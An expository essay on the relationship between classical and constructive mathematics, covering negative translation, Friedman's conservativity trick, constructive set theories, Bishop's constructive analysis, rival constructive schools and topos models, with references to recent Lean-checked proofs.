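Suppose PA proved 0 = 1. Then HA would prove not-not-(0 = 1). HA also proves not-(0 = 1), so it would be inconsistent. Conversely, every theorem of HA is a theorem of PA, so a contradiction in HA is also one in PA. Each system is therefore consistent if the other is. This proof is about as elementary as such proofs get, since a derivation of a contradiction in PA can be rewritten line by line into one in HA.

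After 1933, then, intuitionists could no longer recommend their arithmetic as safer than classical arithmetic, but they could still recommend it as more informative. The same kind of translation turns the classical proof about irrational powers into a constructively valid proof that there cannot fail to be a suitable pair of numbers, but it still doesn't identify which pair works.

### Friedman's placeholder

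Logicians can recover the lost information for Π⁰₂ statements, those of the form "for every n there is an m such that the pair passes this finite check". HA proves every Π⁰₂ statement that PA proves.

Logicians knew this before the 1970s, but their proofs required either a delicate analysis of the structure of proofs in HA or Gödel's elaborate interpretation of HA. Friedman's *Classically and intuitionistically provably recursive functions* (1978) replaced both with a trick. For a fixed number n, let E be the statement "there is an m such that the pair n, m passes the check".

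1. *Negative translation.* PA proves E, so HA proves not-not-E. (The check is decidable, so the double negations inside E drop out.) Written in full, HA proves "if (if E then absurdity) then absurdity".
2. *A placeholder for absurdity.* Go through this HA proof and replace absurdity everywhere with a letter A, which can stand for any statement. Replace every other atomic statement Q with "Q or A". The result is still a proof, and its last line is now "if (if E′ then A) then A", where E′ is "there is an m such that the pair passes the check or A holds".
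3. *Substitution.* Since A can be anything, let it be E. The last line becomes "if (if E′ then E) then E", where E′ is now "there is an m such that the pair passes the check or E holds". But "if E′ then E" is trivially true. If some m passes the check, that is E, and if E holds, that is E too. So HA proves E.

Replacing absurdity with A in the middle step works because intuitionistic logic has only one special rule about absurdity, that everything follows from it. After the replacement, every translated statement follows from A, since each atomic statement now has "or A" attached. The translated axioms of HA are still provable for much the same reasons as before, with each instance of induction again becoming another instance of induction.

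We can also see informally why this ought to work. A classical proof of E typically assumes that no m passes the check and derives an absurdity. Because the assumption is about every m, the proof can use it only by applying it to particular numbers, and eventually it must apply it to one that does pass the check, which is the m we wanted. With Friedman's substitution, the proof yields this number where it would otherwise reach a contradiction.

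The method can remove the two "nots" in front of E only when there is an actual proof of not-not-E. It doesn't establish "if not-not-E then E" as a general principle of HA, so constructivists who would never assume that principle can still use the method.

Selinger illustrates the result with the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, or "for every x there is a prime y at least as large as x". The familiar proof starts by supposing there are only finitely many, and Friedman's method makes it constructive without anyone having to think about primes. This isn't hard to do by hand either, because you can more or less see from Euclid's idea where to look for the next prime. The Collatz conjecture would be a more impressive case. If someone proved it in PA by contradiction, HA would prove it too. Following the path from n until it reaches 1 is already an algorithm, and constructivists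 would gain a proof they accept that it always stops. Logicians have since used related methods to extract explicit numerical bounds from classical proofs.

### One quantifier too many

PA and HA part company at the next level of complexity. Consider this statement:

For every program there is a number s such that, if the program has not halted by step s, it never will.

PA proves it easily. By excluded middle, the program either halts or runs forever. If it halts, let s be the step at which it halts. If it runs forever, any s works.

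HA doesn't prove it. Logicians have shown that whenever HA proves "for every n there is an m such that ...", some program computes a suitable m from n. This result is usually called Church's rule, and Friedman uses it. If HA proved the statement, we would therefore have a program that computes s. We could then find out whether any given program halts by running it for s steps, which Turing's theorem rules out.

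HA can prove that the statement is equivalent to "every program halts or does not", because one can always check whether a program has halted by step s. The statement has the form "for every program there is an s such that for every later step t, ...", which logicians call Π⁰₃. This form has one more quantifier than a Π⁰₂ statement.

Halting is part of a general pattern. In *Conservation theorems on semi-classical arithmetic*, Fujiwara and Kurahashi (2021) determined exactly how much excluded middle a system between HA and PA needs in order to prove every statement of a given form that PA proves. For Π⁰₂ statements it needs none. For Π⁰₃ statements it needs excluded middle for statements of the form "some number passes this check", and adding that much to HA is enough. It is needed because excluded middle for such statements can itself be put in Π⁰₃ form and PA proves it, so any system that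 proves all of PA's Π⁰₃ theorems must prove it too. The same pattern holds at every higher level, where each further alternation of "for every" and "there is" requires more excluded middle.

### The Riemann hypothesis without excluded middle

Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good test of how far this translation reaches, because it looks about as classical as a proof can be. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the axioms that the theorem depends on, as reported by Lean. One of them is Classical.choice, which lets a proof pick an object from any nonempty collection. Lean's library derives excluded middle from this axiom. The list shows that the proof uses choice, but the theorem might be provable without it. Lean's mathematical library uses choice so freely that Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM + Con(ZF)*, avoided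 the library for a theorem where using choice mattered.

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero, which hardly looks like a finite check repeated for every whole number. But Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, proved that it is equivalent to the following inequality. Let σ(n) be the sum of all the divisors of n, and let Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. Then for every n ≥ 1,

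σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · log Hₙ,

where log is the natural logarithm. For n = 12 the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32. So 12 passes, narrowly.

The right-hand side is a real number, which a computer can only approximate. But if the inequality failed for some n, an accurate enough calculation would show it. The inequality is therefore equivalent to "for every n and every k, a calculation to k decimal places shows no failure at n". This is a Π⁰₁ statement, the simplest kind of claim about all whole numbers.

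In principle, the following steps turn the Lean proof into an intuitionistic proof of the inequality. Some are published theorems, and others are inferences from them.

- **From the hypothesis to the inequality, inside Lean.** The equivalence is Lagarias's published theorem, which relies on earlier results by Guy Robin. That someone could write all this out in Lean is an inference, though a safe one, because it is ordinary classical mathematics.
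- **From Lean to set theory.** Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is the standard list of axioms for sets, and ZFC is ZF plus the axiom of choice. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove that Lean and a certain extension of ZFC prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The extension adds infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Any single Lean proof needs only finitely many of them.
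- **Removing choice.** Gödel showed in the 1930s that every universe of sets obeying ZF contains a smaller one, the constructible sets, that obeys ZFC. Both have the same whole numbers. If ZFC proves a statement of arithmetic, the statement holds in the smaller universe and therefore in the larger one, so ZF proves it without choice. This is textbook material, and it still works with inaccessible cardinals added, because they remain inaccessible in the smaller universe.
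- **Removing excluded middle.** Friedman showed in 1973 how to interpret ZF in IZF, a set theory with much the same axioms but intuitionistic logic, and his 1978 paper extends the agreement on Π⁰₂ statements to these two systems. A Π⁰₁ statement doesn't even need the placeholder, since the double negation lands on a decidable check and drops out. These theorems concern ZF without inaccessible cardinals. Intuitionistic versions of the cardinals do exist. Friedman and Scedrov (1984), in *Large sets in intuitionistic set theory*, studied axioms of this kind, and *A Normalizing Intuitionistic Set Theory with Inaccessible Sets* (2007) describes a system that becomes ZF with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals once excluded middle is added. But that the translation carries these axioms across is an inference, and the least secure step in the argument.

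Nobody has written out such a proof, and it would be tedious to read. The Lean version that Alpöge released has about 17 million lines before any translation.

There is also a shorter route, which makes the required assumption clearer. Constructivists accept an argument that Hilbert hoped to use against Brouwer, that any Π⁰₁ statement provable in a consistent system with basic arithmetic is true. So if the steps inside Lean and from Lean to set theory are right, HA proves Lagarias's inequality from one extra assumption, that ZFC with a certain finite number of inaccessible cardinals is consistent. A constructivist who thinks set theory is fiction can follow this reasoning, and can see that any n violating the inequality would produce a contradiction in that set theory. But they may have no reason to believe that the set theory is consistent.

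All this machinery may be unnecessary. Inaccessible cardinals enter because of how Lean organises its types, and number theorists rarely need anything like them. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide to the proof in the style of classical analytic number theory, but the draft of 22 November still leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved and takes some material from the Lean version. If someone showed that PA proves Lagarias's inequality, HA would prove it too, so constructivists would have no grounds to object.

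### Why many constructivists reject IZF

A proof in IZF would satisfy only some constructivists. The others accept its intuitionistic logic but object to its assumptions about which sets exist.

IZF keeps the power set axiom, by which all the subsets of a given set form a set, and unrestricted separation, by which any condition picks out a subset of a given set. These axioms permit impredicative definitions, which define a thing by referring to a collection that includes it. Suppose we define B as the set of whole numbers n such that every set C of whole numbers stands in a certain relation to n. To find out whether 5 belongs to B, we have to consider every C, including B itself. People who think that sets have to be constructed regard this as circular, while those who think that sets exist independently of us regard it as harmless, like picking out the tallest person in a room.

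John Myhill, who devised one of the first constructive set theories in the 1970s, complained in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Set Theory* that "we have no idea of what an arbitrary subset of an infinite set is". He thought functions were different because a function from whole numbers to whole numbers is a rule that one can state, so he allowed the set of all functions from one set to another but left out power sets.

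The best-known system in this spirit is Peter Aczel's constructive set theory, CZF. It restricts separation to conditions that refer only to sets already formed, and it replaces the power set axiom with a weaker one about functions. These changes lower its consistency strength, a ranking of formal systems by which of them can prove which others free of contradiction. IZF is level with ZF on this ranking, and CZF is far below both. Restoring unrestricted separation lifts CZF to the level of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and arbitrary sets of them. Restoring the power set axiom lifts CZF past Zermelo's set theory, an older, weaker relative of ZF.

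Even with IZF's strong axioms, Friedman couldn't interpret ZF in it in 1973 by the negative translation alone, because the translation doesn't preserve extensionality, the principle that sets with the same members are equal. Let S be the set of all programs that either halt or never halt. No particular program can fail to belong to S, so the translation treats S and the set of all programs as having the same members. Translated extensionality would then require the two sets to be not-not-equal, which means not-not-(every program halts or never halts). IZF doesn't prove that, even though it proves the doubly negated claim for each program separately. *A Guide to Krivine Realizability for Set Theory* (2023) explains that Friedman avoided this problem by first interpreting ZF in a set theory without extensionality and then applying the negative translation to that theory. He also had to weaken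 the power set axiom, because its double negation doesn't appear to be provable in IZF.

Friedman's result is for the version of IZF with the axiom of collection rather than replacement. Replacement says that if a rule assigns exactly one object to each member of a set, then those objects form a set. Collection is a variant for rules that may assign several objects. The two axioms are equivalent in classical set theory but not in intuitionistic set theory. Carneiro notes that it is a longstanding open problem whether the version of IZF with replacement is equally strong.

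### Martin-Löf's abyss

For a time it seemed that the translation could be extended further. In 1968 Georg Kreisel proposed that constructivists accept intuitionistic second-order arithmetic, into which the classical version translates easily. Myhill extended the idea to stronger systems, and Friedman extended it to set theory. Martin-Löf, a leading figure in constructive mathematics, recalls that he accepted impredicative principles for about a year and a half. Then in 1971 Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from the first version of Martin-Löf's type theory, a foundation for mathematics in which every object has a type, such as "whole number". That version combined impredicative definitions with the idea that a proposition is the collection of its proofs. Martin-Löf concluded that the idea about propositions was right and gave up the impredicative definitions.

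Gentzen's successors in proof theory spent some sixty years extending the method of his consistency proof for PA to stronger systems. For each system, they tried to find how long an ordering the induction needed and a constructive theory that could justify that induction. PA and HA need orderings of the same length. Martin-Löf estimates that Brouwer's own methods reach roughly the level of CZF. In the 1990s Michael Rathjen and Anton Setzer got well beyond that level. But nobody had reached full second-order arithmetic, which Hilbert's problem about the consistency of analysis came to be about, or anything stronger.

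Martin-Löf describes an abyss separating the systems whose principles he considers evident on a constructive understanding from second-order arithmetic, ZF and their intuitionistic counterparts. He saw no sign of a new constructive principle strong enough to bridge it. He calls this the second failure of Hilbert's programme, after the one Gödel brought about, because even the strongest constructive methods now seemed unable to prove classical mathematics consistent.

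Adding excluded middle to CZF gives the whole of ZF, a much stronger theory. Martin-Löf therefore thinks excluded middle belongs with the large-cardinal axioms, such as the one asserting that inaccessible cardinals exist. Set theorists explore the consequences of such axioms without claiming that they are evident, and trust them largely because nobody has found a contradiction. Martin-Löf grants that we have plenty of this kind of evidence for classical mathematics, but he denies that we have any other kind.

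Adding excluded middle to CZF restores the power set axiom, which Myhill had excluded. With excluded middle, each member of a set A is either in a given subset or not, so there is a function that assigns 1 to the members in the subset and 0 to the rest. Every subset of A therefore corresponds to a function from A to {0, 1}. CZF's axiom about functions already provides the set of all such functions, so CZF with excluded middle also provides the set of all subsets of A.

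Arithmetic has no such axiom. PA has full excluded middle and is exactly as likely to be consistent as HA, so Martin-Löf's ranking depends on which theory one adds excluded middle to. His abyss separates predicative from impredicative mathematics. Adding excluded middle is one way to cross it, but IZF is on the far side without assuming excluded middle.

A classical mathematician could question Martin-Löf's use of the word "evident". His first type theory presumably seemed evident to him too, until Girard showed it was inconsistent. Decades of use without a contradiction may be better evidence than a feeling of understanding. Constructivists can reply that they learned from Girard's paradox which principle to distrust, and gave it up. This seems fair, but it means constructive evidence also improves by trial and error, so the difference between the two kinds of evidence looks more like one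 of degree.

### Excluded middle without choice

Carneiro showed in September 2026 that Lean's type theory with excluded middle, but without any form of choice, proves that ZF is consistent. The axiom of choice is therefore not needed to reach the strength of ZF. Excluded middle and choice usually come together in Lean, and before 2026 there was good reason to think that choice accounted for much of the large increase in strength.

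The standard way to represent a set in a type theory is as a tree, in which each branch from the root leads to the tree of one of the set's members. These trees satisfy all of Zermelo's axioms. The difficulty is replacement, which ZF has and Zermelo's theory lacks. Replacement forms a new set from the objects that a rule assigns to the members of an existing set, and to build the new set's tree we need those objects themselves. In Lean, proving that exactly one suitable object exists doesn't give us the object. The axiom of choice does, so it was natural to expect that Lean without choice would be much weaker than ZF.

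Carneiro's proof relies on an exception to one of Lean's rules. Lean normally forbids using a proof to build an object, but it allows this for proofs that a process of descent always ends, because programs that call themselves need such proofs in order to run. Carneiro designed a process of this kind that starts from only a description of an ordinal (a stage in the building-up of the universe of sets) and constructs the ordinal itself. If the process works for every ordinal, replacement holds and the trees form a model of ZF. If it gets stuck, then at the first ordinal where this happens, the sets formed so far are already a model of ZF. Either way, ZF has a model, so it is consistent. Splitting into these cases without knowing which one holds is a typical use of excluded middle. Lean has checked the proof, and Carneiro credits Anthropic's Claude with proposing several of the constructions,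 including this process.

The theorem adds to the case that excluded middle brings great strength, though it doesn't quite confirm Martin-Löf's picture. Lean's type theory without any axioms is constructive in the sense that it doesn't assume excluded middle, but it allows impredicative definitions of propositions, so Martin-Löf would not accept it as a starting point. Nobody knows how strong it is by itself, either. Carneiro leaves open whether it can prove ZF consistent with no extra assumption. If it can, excluded middle would not be responsible for the increase in strength.

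The proof doesn't need excluded middle itself, only its double negation, "not-not-(for every statement P, P or not-P)". This differs from the theorem with which the negative translation begins only in the position of the two "nots", which in that theorem come after "for every statement P". Intuitionistic logic proves not-not-(P or not-P) for each P, but it cannot in general move the double negation to the front. Extensionality failed for the same reason.

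### What each side gets from the translation

The translations reassure classical mathematicians, because anyone who trusts HA has to trust PA as well, and anyone who trusts IZF has to trust ZF. Constructivists can accept, without further work, every Π⁰₂ statement that PA proves. This gives them many theorems, since number theorists spend much of their time on Π⁰₁ and Π⁰₂ statements. The intuitionist in Heyting's dialogue claimed not to understand what classical mathematicians were talking about. The translation gives him a meaning for each sentence of classical arithmetic, and under that meaning the classical proofs are correct.

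A constructivist who accepts the translation doesn't have to agree that it captures what classical mathematicians meant, and they may not agree either. On the translated reading, a classical mathematician who says "there exists" has only denied that no such object exists. The translation guarantees that the two sides will never contradict each other over this, but it doesn't settle whether the denial counts as an existence theorem. A translation between moral theories would invite a similar objection if it kept each theory consistent but changed what "ought" meant. Beyond Π⁰₂ statements, the difference also matters in practice, because the classical theorem may give no method for finding the object.

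The translation also links the consistency of classical and constructive systems, more closely in some places than in others. If someone found a contradiction in PA, HA would be inconsistent too, so neither side could hope to win in arithmetic through the other's collapse. Set theory is different because a contradiction in ZF would make IZF inconsistent as well, but CZF and Martin-Löf's later type theory might survive. Constructivists who had kept to those surviving systems would then have been right to do so, and many classical mathematicians would presumably want to join them.

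## Bishop's common core and the schools that contradict one another

Classical and constructive mathematicians also share a large body of theorems that need no translation. The American mathematician Errett Bishop did the most to build it up. His *Foundations of Constructive Analysis* (1967) rebuilt much of analysis (the theory of limits, calculus and functions of real numbers) using intuitionistic logic and no principle that a classical mathematician would reject. Every theorem of Bishop-style mathematics, or BISH, is therefore also a theorem of classical mathematics. The other main constructive schools accept these theorems too, although outside BISH they contradict both classical mathematics and each other.

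### What Bishop rebuilt

When Bishop began, most mathematicians thought that giving up excluded middle meant giving up most of analysis. Hilbert had compared it to forbidding a boxer to use his fists. Bishop had made his name as a classical analyst, and in about two years he found constructive versions of Lebesgue's theory of integration, the spectral theorem used in quantum mechanics, and much else. Crosilla, in *Bishop's Mathematics*, quotes the logician Solomon Feferman's remark that a mathematician with no philosophical preparation could read Bishop's book as ordinary classical mathematics, though some of the definitions and proofs would seem oddly complicated.

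Bishop never defined the "method" that a constructive existence proof has to contain. The Russian constructivists identified methods with computer programs, while Brouwer also allowed sequences that follow no rule. Bishop's proofs don't depend on either choice, so the Russian constructivists and Brouwer's followers can both accept them, and so can classical mathematicians, who don't require a method.

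For Bishop, a real number is a sequence of fractions x₁, x₂, x₃, ... such that, for all m and n,

|xₘ − xₙ| ≤ 1/m + 1/n.

This guarantees that xₙ is within 1/n of the number, so anyone who wants the number to within a thousandth can look up x₁₀₀₀. The definition in classical textbooks usually requires only that the terms eventually get as close together as we like, without specifying how soon. Two sequences x and y represent the same number if |xₙ − yₙ| ≤ 2/n for every n.

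We can't always tell whether two such numbers are equal, but we can use a substitute that is nearly as useful. If a is less than b, then for any number c we can establish either that c is greater than a or that c is less than b. We calculate c accurately enough to compare it roughly with the midpoint between a and b. If c lies between a and b, both answers are correct, so we can accept either.

In 1967, Bishop claimed not to know of any interesting theorem that had a constructive statement but no easy constructive proof. In *Schizophrenia in Contemporary Mathematics* (1973), he considered a hypothetical proof of Goldbach's conjecture or Fermat's last theorem that used excluded middle. He doubted that he would find it completely convincing, but said the problem was only hypothetical because such proofs did not seem to arise. Classical proofs of this kind have since appeared, including Andrew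 Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's last theorem and Alpöge and Claude's Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Both theorems are equivalent to Π⁰₁ statements, so Bishop's followers can accept them if they trust the consistency of the systems used in the proofs.

### Finding where a curve crosses zero

The intermediate value theorem illustrates how a classical theorem changes in BISH. Classically, if a continuous function is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other, it equals zero somewhere in between. A constructive proof would require a method for finding the crossing point, and for some simple functions nobody has one.

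To build such a function, we need a number c whose sign nobody knows. Go through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes. If there is none, c is 0. If the first one is in nth place on the list, c is 1/2ⁿ when n is even and −1/2ⁿ when n is odd. We can calculate c to any accuracy by checking enough even numbers. Now let

f(x) = min(x − 1, 0) + max(x − 2, 0) + c

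for x between 0 and 3. Without the c, the graph climbs from −1 to 0, runs level along zero from x = 1 to x = 2, and then climbs to 1. Adding c raises or lowers the whole graph slightly, which has a large effect on where it crosses zero:

- If c is positive, the only crossing is at 1 − c, which is less than 1.
- If c is negative, the only crossing is at 2 − c, which is more than 2.
- If c is 0, every point from 1 to 2 is a crossing.

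If we had a method for computing a crossing point x, we could calculate x accurately enough to show that it is greater than 1 or that it is less than 2. If x is greater than 1, then c isn't positive, so the first counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, if there is one, is in an odd place on the list. If x is less than 2, the first counterexample, if there is one, is in an even place. Nobody knows how to find out either of these things without settling the conjecture.

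The general principle here is the lesser limited principle of omniscience (LLPO): if an infinite sequence of zeros and ones contains at most a single one, then either all its even-numbered terms are zero or all its odd-numbered terms are. LLPO follows from the limited principle of omniscience (LPO), under which every infinite sequence of zeros and ones either has only zeros or contains a one. Although LLPO is weaker, constructivists have no more hope of proving it than LPO.

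Bishop's remedy was to ask for a point where the function is nearly zero. For any positive number ε, however small, BISH proves that there is an x for which f(x) is between −ε and ε. The proof repeatedly halves the interval:

1. Calculate f at the midpoint to within ε/4.
2. If the calculated value is between −ε/2 and ε/2, stop, because the true value is between −ε and ε.
3. Otherwise the true value is far enough from zero for us to know its sign. Keep the half of the interval on which f still goes from negative to positive, and start again.

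This has to end because Bishop's definition of a continuous function on an interval requires a rule that gives, for any ε, a distance within which the function's values differ by less than ε. When the interval is shorter than that distance, f is negative at one end and positive at the other but changes by less than ε between them, so its value at either end is within ε of zero. For the function above, x = 1.5 is good enough for any practical purpose, because the value there is c, and the computer searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture show that c is less than 1/2^(10¹⁸) in size.

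BISH also proves that an exact crossing point exists if the function meets an extra condition, such as being a polynomial, or having nonzero values arbitrarily close to every point, which rules out a level stretch at zero. Mandelkern, a follower of Bishop, argues in *Constructive Mathematics* that the approximate version matters more because it applies to more functions and approximate solutions are usually enough. He still finds the classical theorem useful because it shows that constructivists needn't waste time looking for a continuous curve that gets from one side of zero to the other without crossing it.

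Many classical theorems split in this way into several constructive ones, but some were harder to make constructive. Suppose we rotate a circle repeatedly through a fixed angle and average the values of a function at the points we land on. By the ergodic theorem, these averages almost always converge to a limit. If the angle is zero, we never leave the starting point, so the limit can change abruptly as soon as the angle differs from zero. No precision chosen in advance guarantees that an approximation of the angle can rule out zero. Bishop replaced the limit with inequalities that restrict how much the averages can fluctuate. In 1973 he acknowledged that the systematic rebuilding of algebra had hardly begun, that he had no satisfactory version of general topology, and that one part of his own book recovered the classical results but was ugly.

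### Three ways to go beyond BISH

Brouwer's intuitionism adds principles about choice sequences, whose terms someone picks one at a time. At any moment only finitely many terms exist. A rule that assigns a whole number to every such sequence must therefore give its answer after finitely many terms, and give the same answer for any other sequence that begins with those terms. Brouwer applied the same reasoning to sequences that approximate real numbers and concluded that every function defined on all the real numbers is continuous.

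For Brouwer, the rule that gives 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others doesn't define a function on all the real numbers, although in classical mathematics it defines a discontinuous one. Someone who is constructing a number by choosing successive approximations, and has chosen 0, 0, 0 so far, may or may not go on to make it slightly negative. Until that is settled, the rule gives no value.

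Brouwer also proved that every function on the interval from 0 to 1 is uniformly continuous, meaning that for each ε there is a single distance such that any two points closer than that have values within ε of each other. His proof used his fan theorem, which is about trees that split into finitely many branches at each step. The theorem is that if points on such a tree are marked so that every infinite path eventually reaches a mark, then there is a number N such that every path reaches a mark within N steps. Let the paths be sequences of approximations to the numbers from 0 to 1, and mark each point at which the approximations so far determine the function's value to within ε. Every path reaches a mark because the function is continuous. N steps are therefore always enough, so one distance works for the whole interval.

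The Russian school, which A.A. Markov founded in the late 1940s, accepts only what a computer program can calculate. Its real numbers are programs that produce approximations. Under this restriction, there is an increasing sequence of fractions between 0 and 1 with no limit, as Ernst Specker proved in 1949.

One way to build such a sequence is to number all computer programs and let rₙ be the sum of 1/2ᵏ for every program k among the first n that halts within n steps. The terms never decrease and never exceed 1. Suppose some program could compute their limit. To find out whether program k ever halts, we would calculate terms until one was less than 1/2ᵏ below the limit. If program k had not contributed to the sum by then, it never would, because adding 1/2ᵏ would take the sum past the limit. We could then decide by computer whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.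 Classical mathematicians agree with all of this but add that the sequence converges to a number that no program can compute. In the Russian school there is no such number, and Specker's sequence eventually stays a definite distance away from each number that does exist.

We can use the sequence to contradict Brouwer. We leave out any repeated terms and draw a graph on the interval from 0 to 1 that is zero except for a narrow tent of height n over the nth term, with no two tents overlapping. Near any given number there are only finitely many tents, so the function is continuous there. But the tents get higher without limit, and a uniformly continuous function on this interval must be bounded. The Russian school accepts this as a function on the whole interval, but Brouwer's theorem rules it out, even though the two schools share the same logic and the same objection to excluded middle.

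The Russian school also adopts Markov's principle, under which a sequence of zeros and ones contains a one if assuming that all its terms are zero leads to a contradiction. Markov reasoned that a search through the terms must eventually find a one. Most other constructivists distrust the principle because it sets no limit on how long the search will take.

Classical mathematicians add excluded middle, and usually the axiom of choice, to BISH. The table compares the results and is based mainly on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

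| Principle | BISH | Classical mathematics | Brouwer's intuitionism | Russian school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | undecided | true | false | false |
| LLPO | undecided | true | false | false |
| Markov's principle | undecided | true | not assumed, but consistent with the continuity principles | true |
| Fan theorem | undecided | true | true | false |

Every theorem of BISH has to hold in all the other columns. BISH therefore can't prove LPO, LLPO or the fan theorem, since each is false in at least one of them. Logicians have used Kripke models to show that BISH can't prove Markov's principle either. BISH also can't refute any of these four principles, because all of them hold in classical mathematics.

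Bishop deliberately kept BISH this way. He found it inconceivable that anyone would ever prove LPO, but he was reluctant to accept "not LPO" as a theorem because his conviction was more a gut reaction than something he could prove to others. Nearly every constructivist finds "not LPO" plausible, but Bishop noted that if he accepted it, his theorems would no longer have to be classically valid.

### Measuring what a theorem costs

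Mathematicians can use the undecided principles to measure how far a classical theorem is from being constructive. Around 2000, Hajime Ishihara in Japan and Wim Veldman in the Netherlands independently began doing this systematically, in a research programme called constructive reverse mathematics. For a given theorem, they look for a principle that is equivalent to it over BISH, meaning that adding either one to BISH makes the other provable.

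The exact intermediate value theorem is equivalent to LLPO. The level function above shows in outline why the theorem implies LLPO. Conversely, LLPO implies that every real number is either at least zero or at most zero. This lets us prove the theorem by repeatedly halving the interval, because we can decide at each midpoint which half to keep.

The theorem that every bounded increasing sequence has a limit requires the stronger principle LPO. Any sequence of 0s and 1s can be made into one that never decreases by changing every term after the first 1, if there is one, to 1. By the theorem, the new sequence has a limit, and a rough calculation will show whether that limit is near 0 or near 1. If it is near 0, the original sequence has only 0s, and if it is near 1, a search will find a 1. Bishop compared such sequences to someone who pretends to settle down at a limit and jumps as soon as you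 are convinced.

The theorem that every non-empty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound requires a still stronger principle, the full law of excluded middle. Classical textbooks treat these three theorems as closely related ways of saying that the real line has no gaps. A classical mathematician cannot rank them by strength in this way, because classically all three principles are true. In BISH the three theorems require principles of different strengths, and the approximate intermediate value theorem can be proved without any additional principle.

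### Models in which Brouwer is right

It is contradictory to assert both that every function on the interval is continuous and that some function isn't. But "no number has the square −1", said of the real numbers, doesn't contradict "some number has the square −1", said of the complex numbers, because the two sentences describe different structures. Classical mathematicians can treat Brouwer's theorem in the same way by constructing a structure in which it holds.

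The method is a form of realizability, which the logician Stephen Kleene introduced in 1945. In one version, we represent every object by infinite sequences of whole numbers. The sequences for a real number list fractions that approximate it. A sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that ..." counts as true if some continuous operation turns any sequence for x into a sequence for a suitable y. "Continuous" here means that each term of the result depends on only finitely many terms of the input. No such operation represents the function that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, since no finite list of approximations to zero shows that the number isn't slightly negative. The jump function is therefore missing from this structure. Bauer (2023), in *Exploring strange new worlds of mathematics*, suggests calling the structure "Brouwer's paradise", because every function on the interval is uniformly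 continuous there. If we use programs instead of sequences, and computable operations instead of continuous ones, we get a structure in which Specker's theorem holds.

Each structure is a topos, a universe of mathematical objects in which one can form products, subsets and sets of functions and reason with intuitionistic logic. A proof that uses only this logic and these constructions is valid in every topos. Classical mathematicians therefore have a reason to avoid excluded middle that is independent of Brouwer's philosophy, since one proof establishes a result in many structures.

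BISH is not quite the neutral ground that its users sometimes take it to be, because the schools share fewer theorems as more of them are counted. Bishop allowed countable choice, the principle that if there is an object of some kind for each whole number, then there is a sequence containing one for each. He thought this followed from the meaning of "there is", and he could use it to prove Georg Cantor's theorem that no sequence contains all the real numbers. But Bauer and James Hanson constructed a topos in which a sequence does contain all of them, so countable choice must fail there.

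Some toposes contain mathematics that classical logic would make impossible. In smooth infinitesimal analysis, a system due to William Lawvere, there are quantities d so small that d² = 0. For every function f and number x, there is exactly one slope b such that

f(x + d) = f(x) + b · d

for all of these quantities. If f(x) = x², then (x + d)² = x² + 2xd + d² = x² + 2xd, so the slope is 2x. That is the derivative, and we found it without taking a limit, much as mathematicians did in the seventeenth century.

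This system refutes excluded middle. Suppose each d were either zero or different from zero. We can divide by anything different from zero, so if d were different from zero, we could divide d² = 0 by d and get d = 0, a contradiction. So every d would be zero. But then any slope b would satisfy the equation, and there is supposed to be only one. So it is false that every d is either zero or different from zero, even though the same argument shows that no particular d is different from zero. Bauer mentions a topos, named after Eduardo Dubuc, with a version of the real line that contains such infinitesimals and on which every function is differentiable. Anyone who trusts the classical construction of such a topos must accept that the system is consistent.

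An intuitionist need not accept that Brouwer's theorem is only about a structure of this kind. The sequences in Bauer's example are complete infinite objects in a classical universe, while Brouwer's choice sequences are never complete. His theorems are true in the structure, but he wasn't talking about it. Saying that he was, even unknowingly, assumes that all mathematics takes place in the classical universe, which he denied. Classical mathematicians could raise the same objection to the negative translation.

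Bishop had little patience with this way of settling the matter. In a passage that Crosilla quotes, he mocked logicians for taking formal systems "all detached from reality" and interpreting them within one another to try to learn what the real numbers are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy more cautiously calls intuitionistic and classical mathematics incomparable, because words such as "function" and "real number" mean different things in each. Whoever is right, the models show that if classical mathematics is consistent, Brouwer's theorem can't lead to a contradiction, so classical mathematicians can't refute him from his own principles.

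### Bishop's attacks on classical mathematics

Bishop described his book as constructivist propaganda. He hoped to hasten "the inevitable day when constructive mathematics will be the accepted norm", not to provide common ground. He then lectured across the United States. Crosilla reports that Bishop drew large audiences but made few converts, and that he suspected one of his tours had done more harm than good.

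In his 1973 lectures, Bishop accused mathematicians of a "debasement of meaning" because they would not examine what they meant by "there exists". Constructive mathematics, he said, describes what finite beings can do, and classical mathematics describes what God can do. He insisted that he meant this seriously, as the best foundation he could find for classical practice. He said classical mathematicians should decide which infinite powers to grant God, such as the power to search an infinite sequence, which the limited principle of omniscience (LPO) describes. Each of their theorems A then becomes the constructive theorem "LPO implies A". Bishop felt that proving A itself was usually worth the extra effort.

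He did not want to stop classical mathematicians from working with whatever numbers they liked, but he did want them to say which ones anybody could compute. His example of a number that nobody could compute was the one that is 0 if the Riemann hypothesis is true and 1 if it is false. (Alpöge and Claude's proof of November 2026 shows that this number is 0, so the example now needs a conjecture that is still open.)

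Bishop criticized other constructivists almost as harshly. He wrote that Brouwer's theory of choice sequences seemed to be made of "very tenuous mathematical substance", and that Brouwer's followers had lost contact with numerical meaning by adopting axioms that make every function continuous. He thought the Russian school's insistence on computer programs complicated the mathematics without making it more precise.

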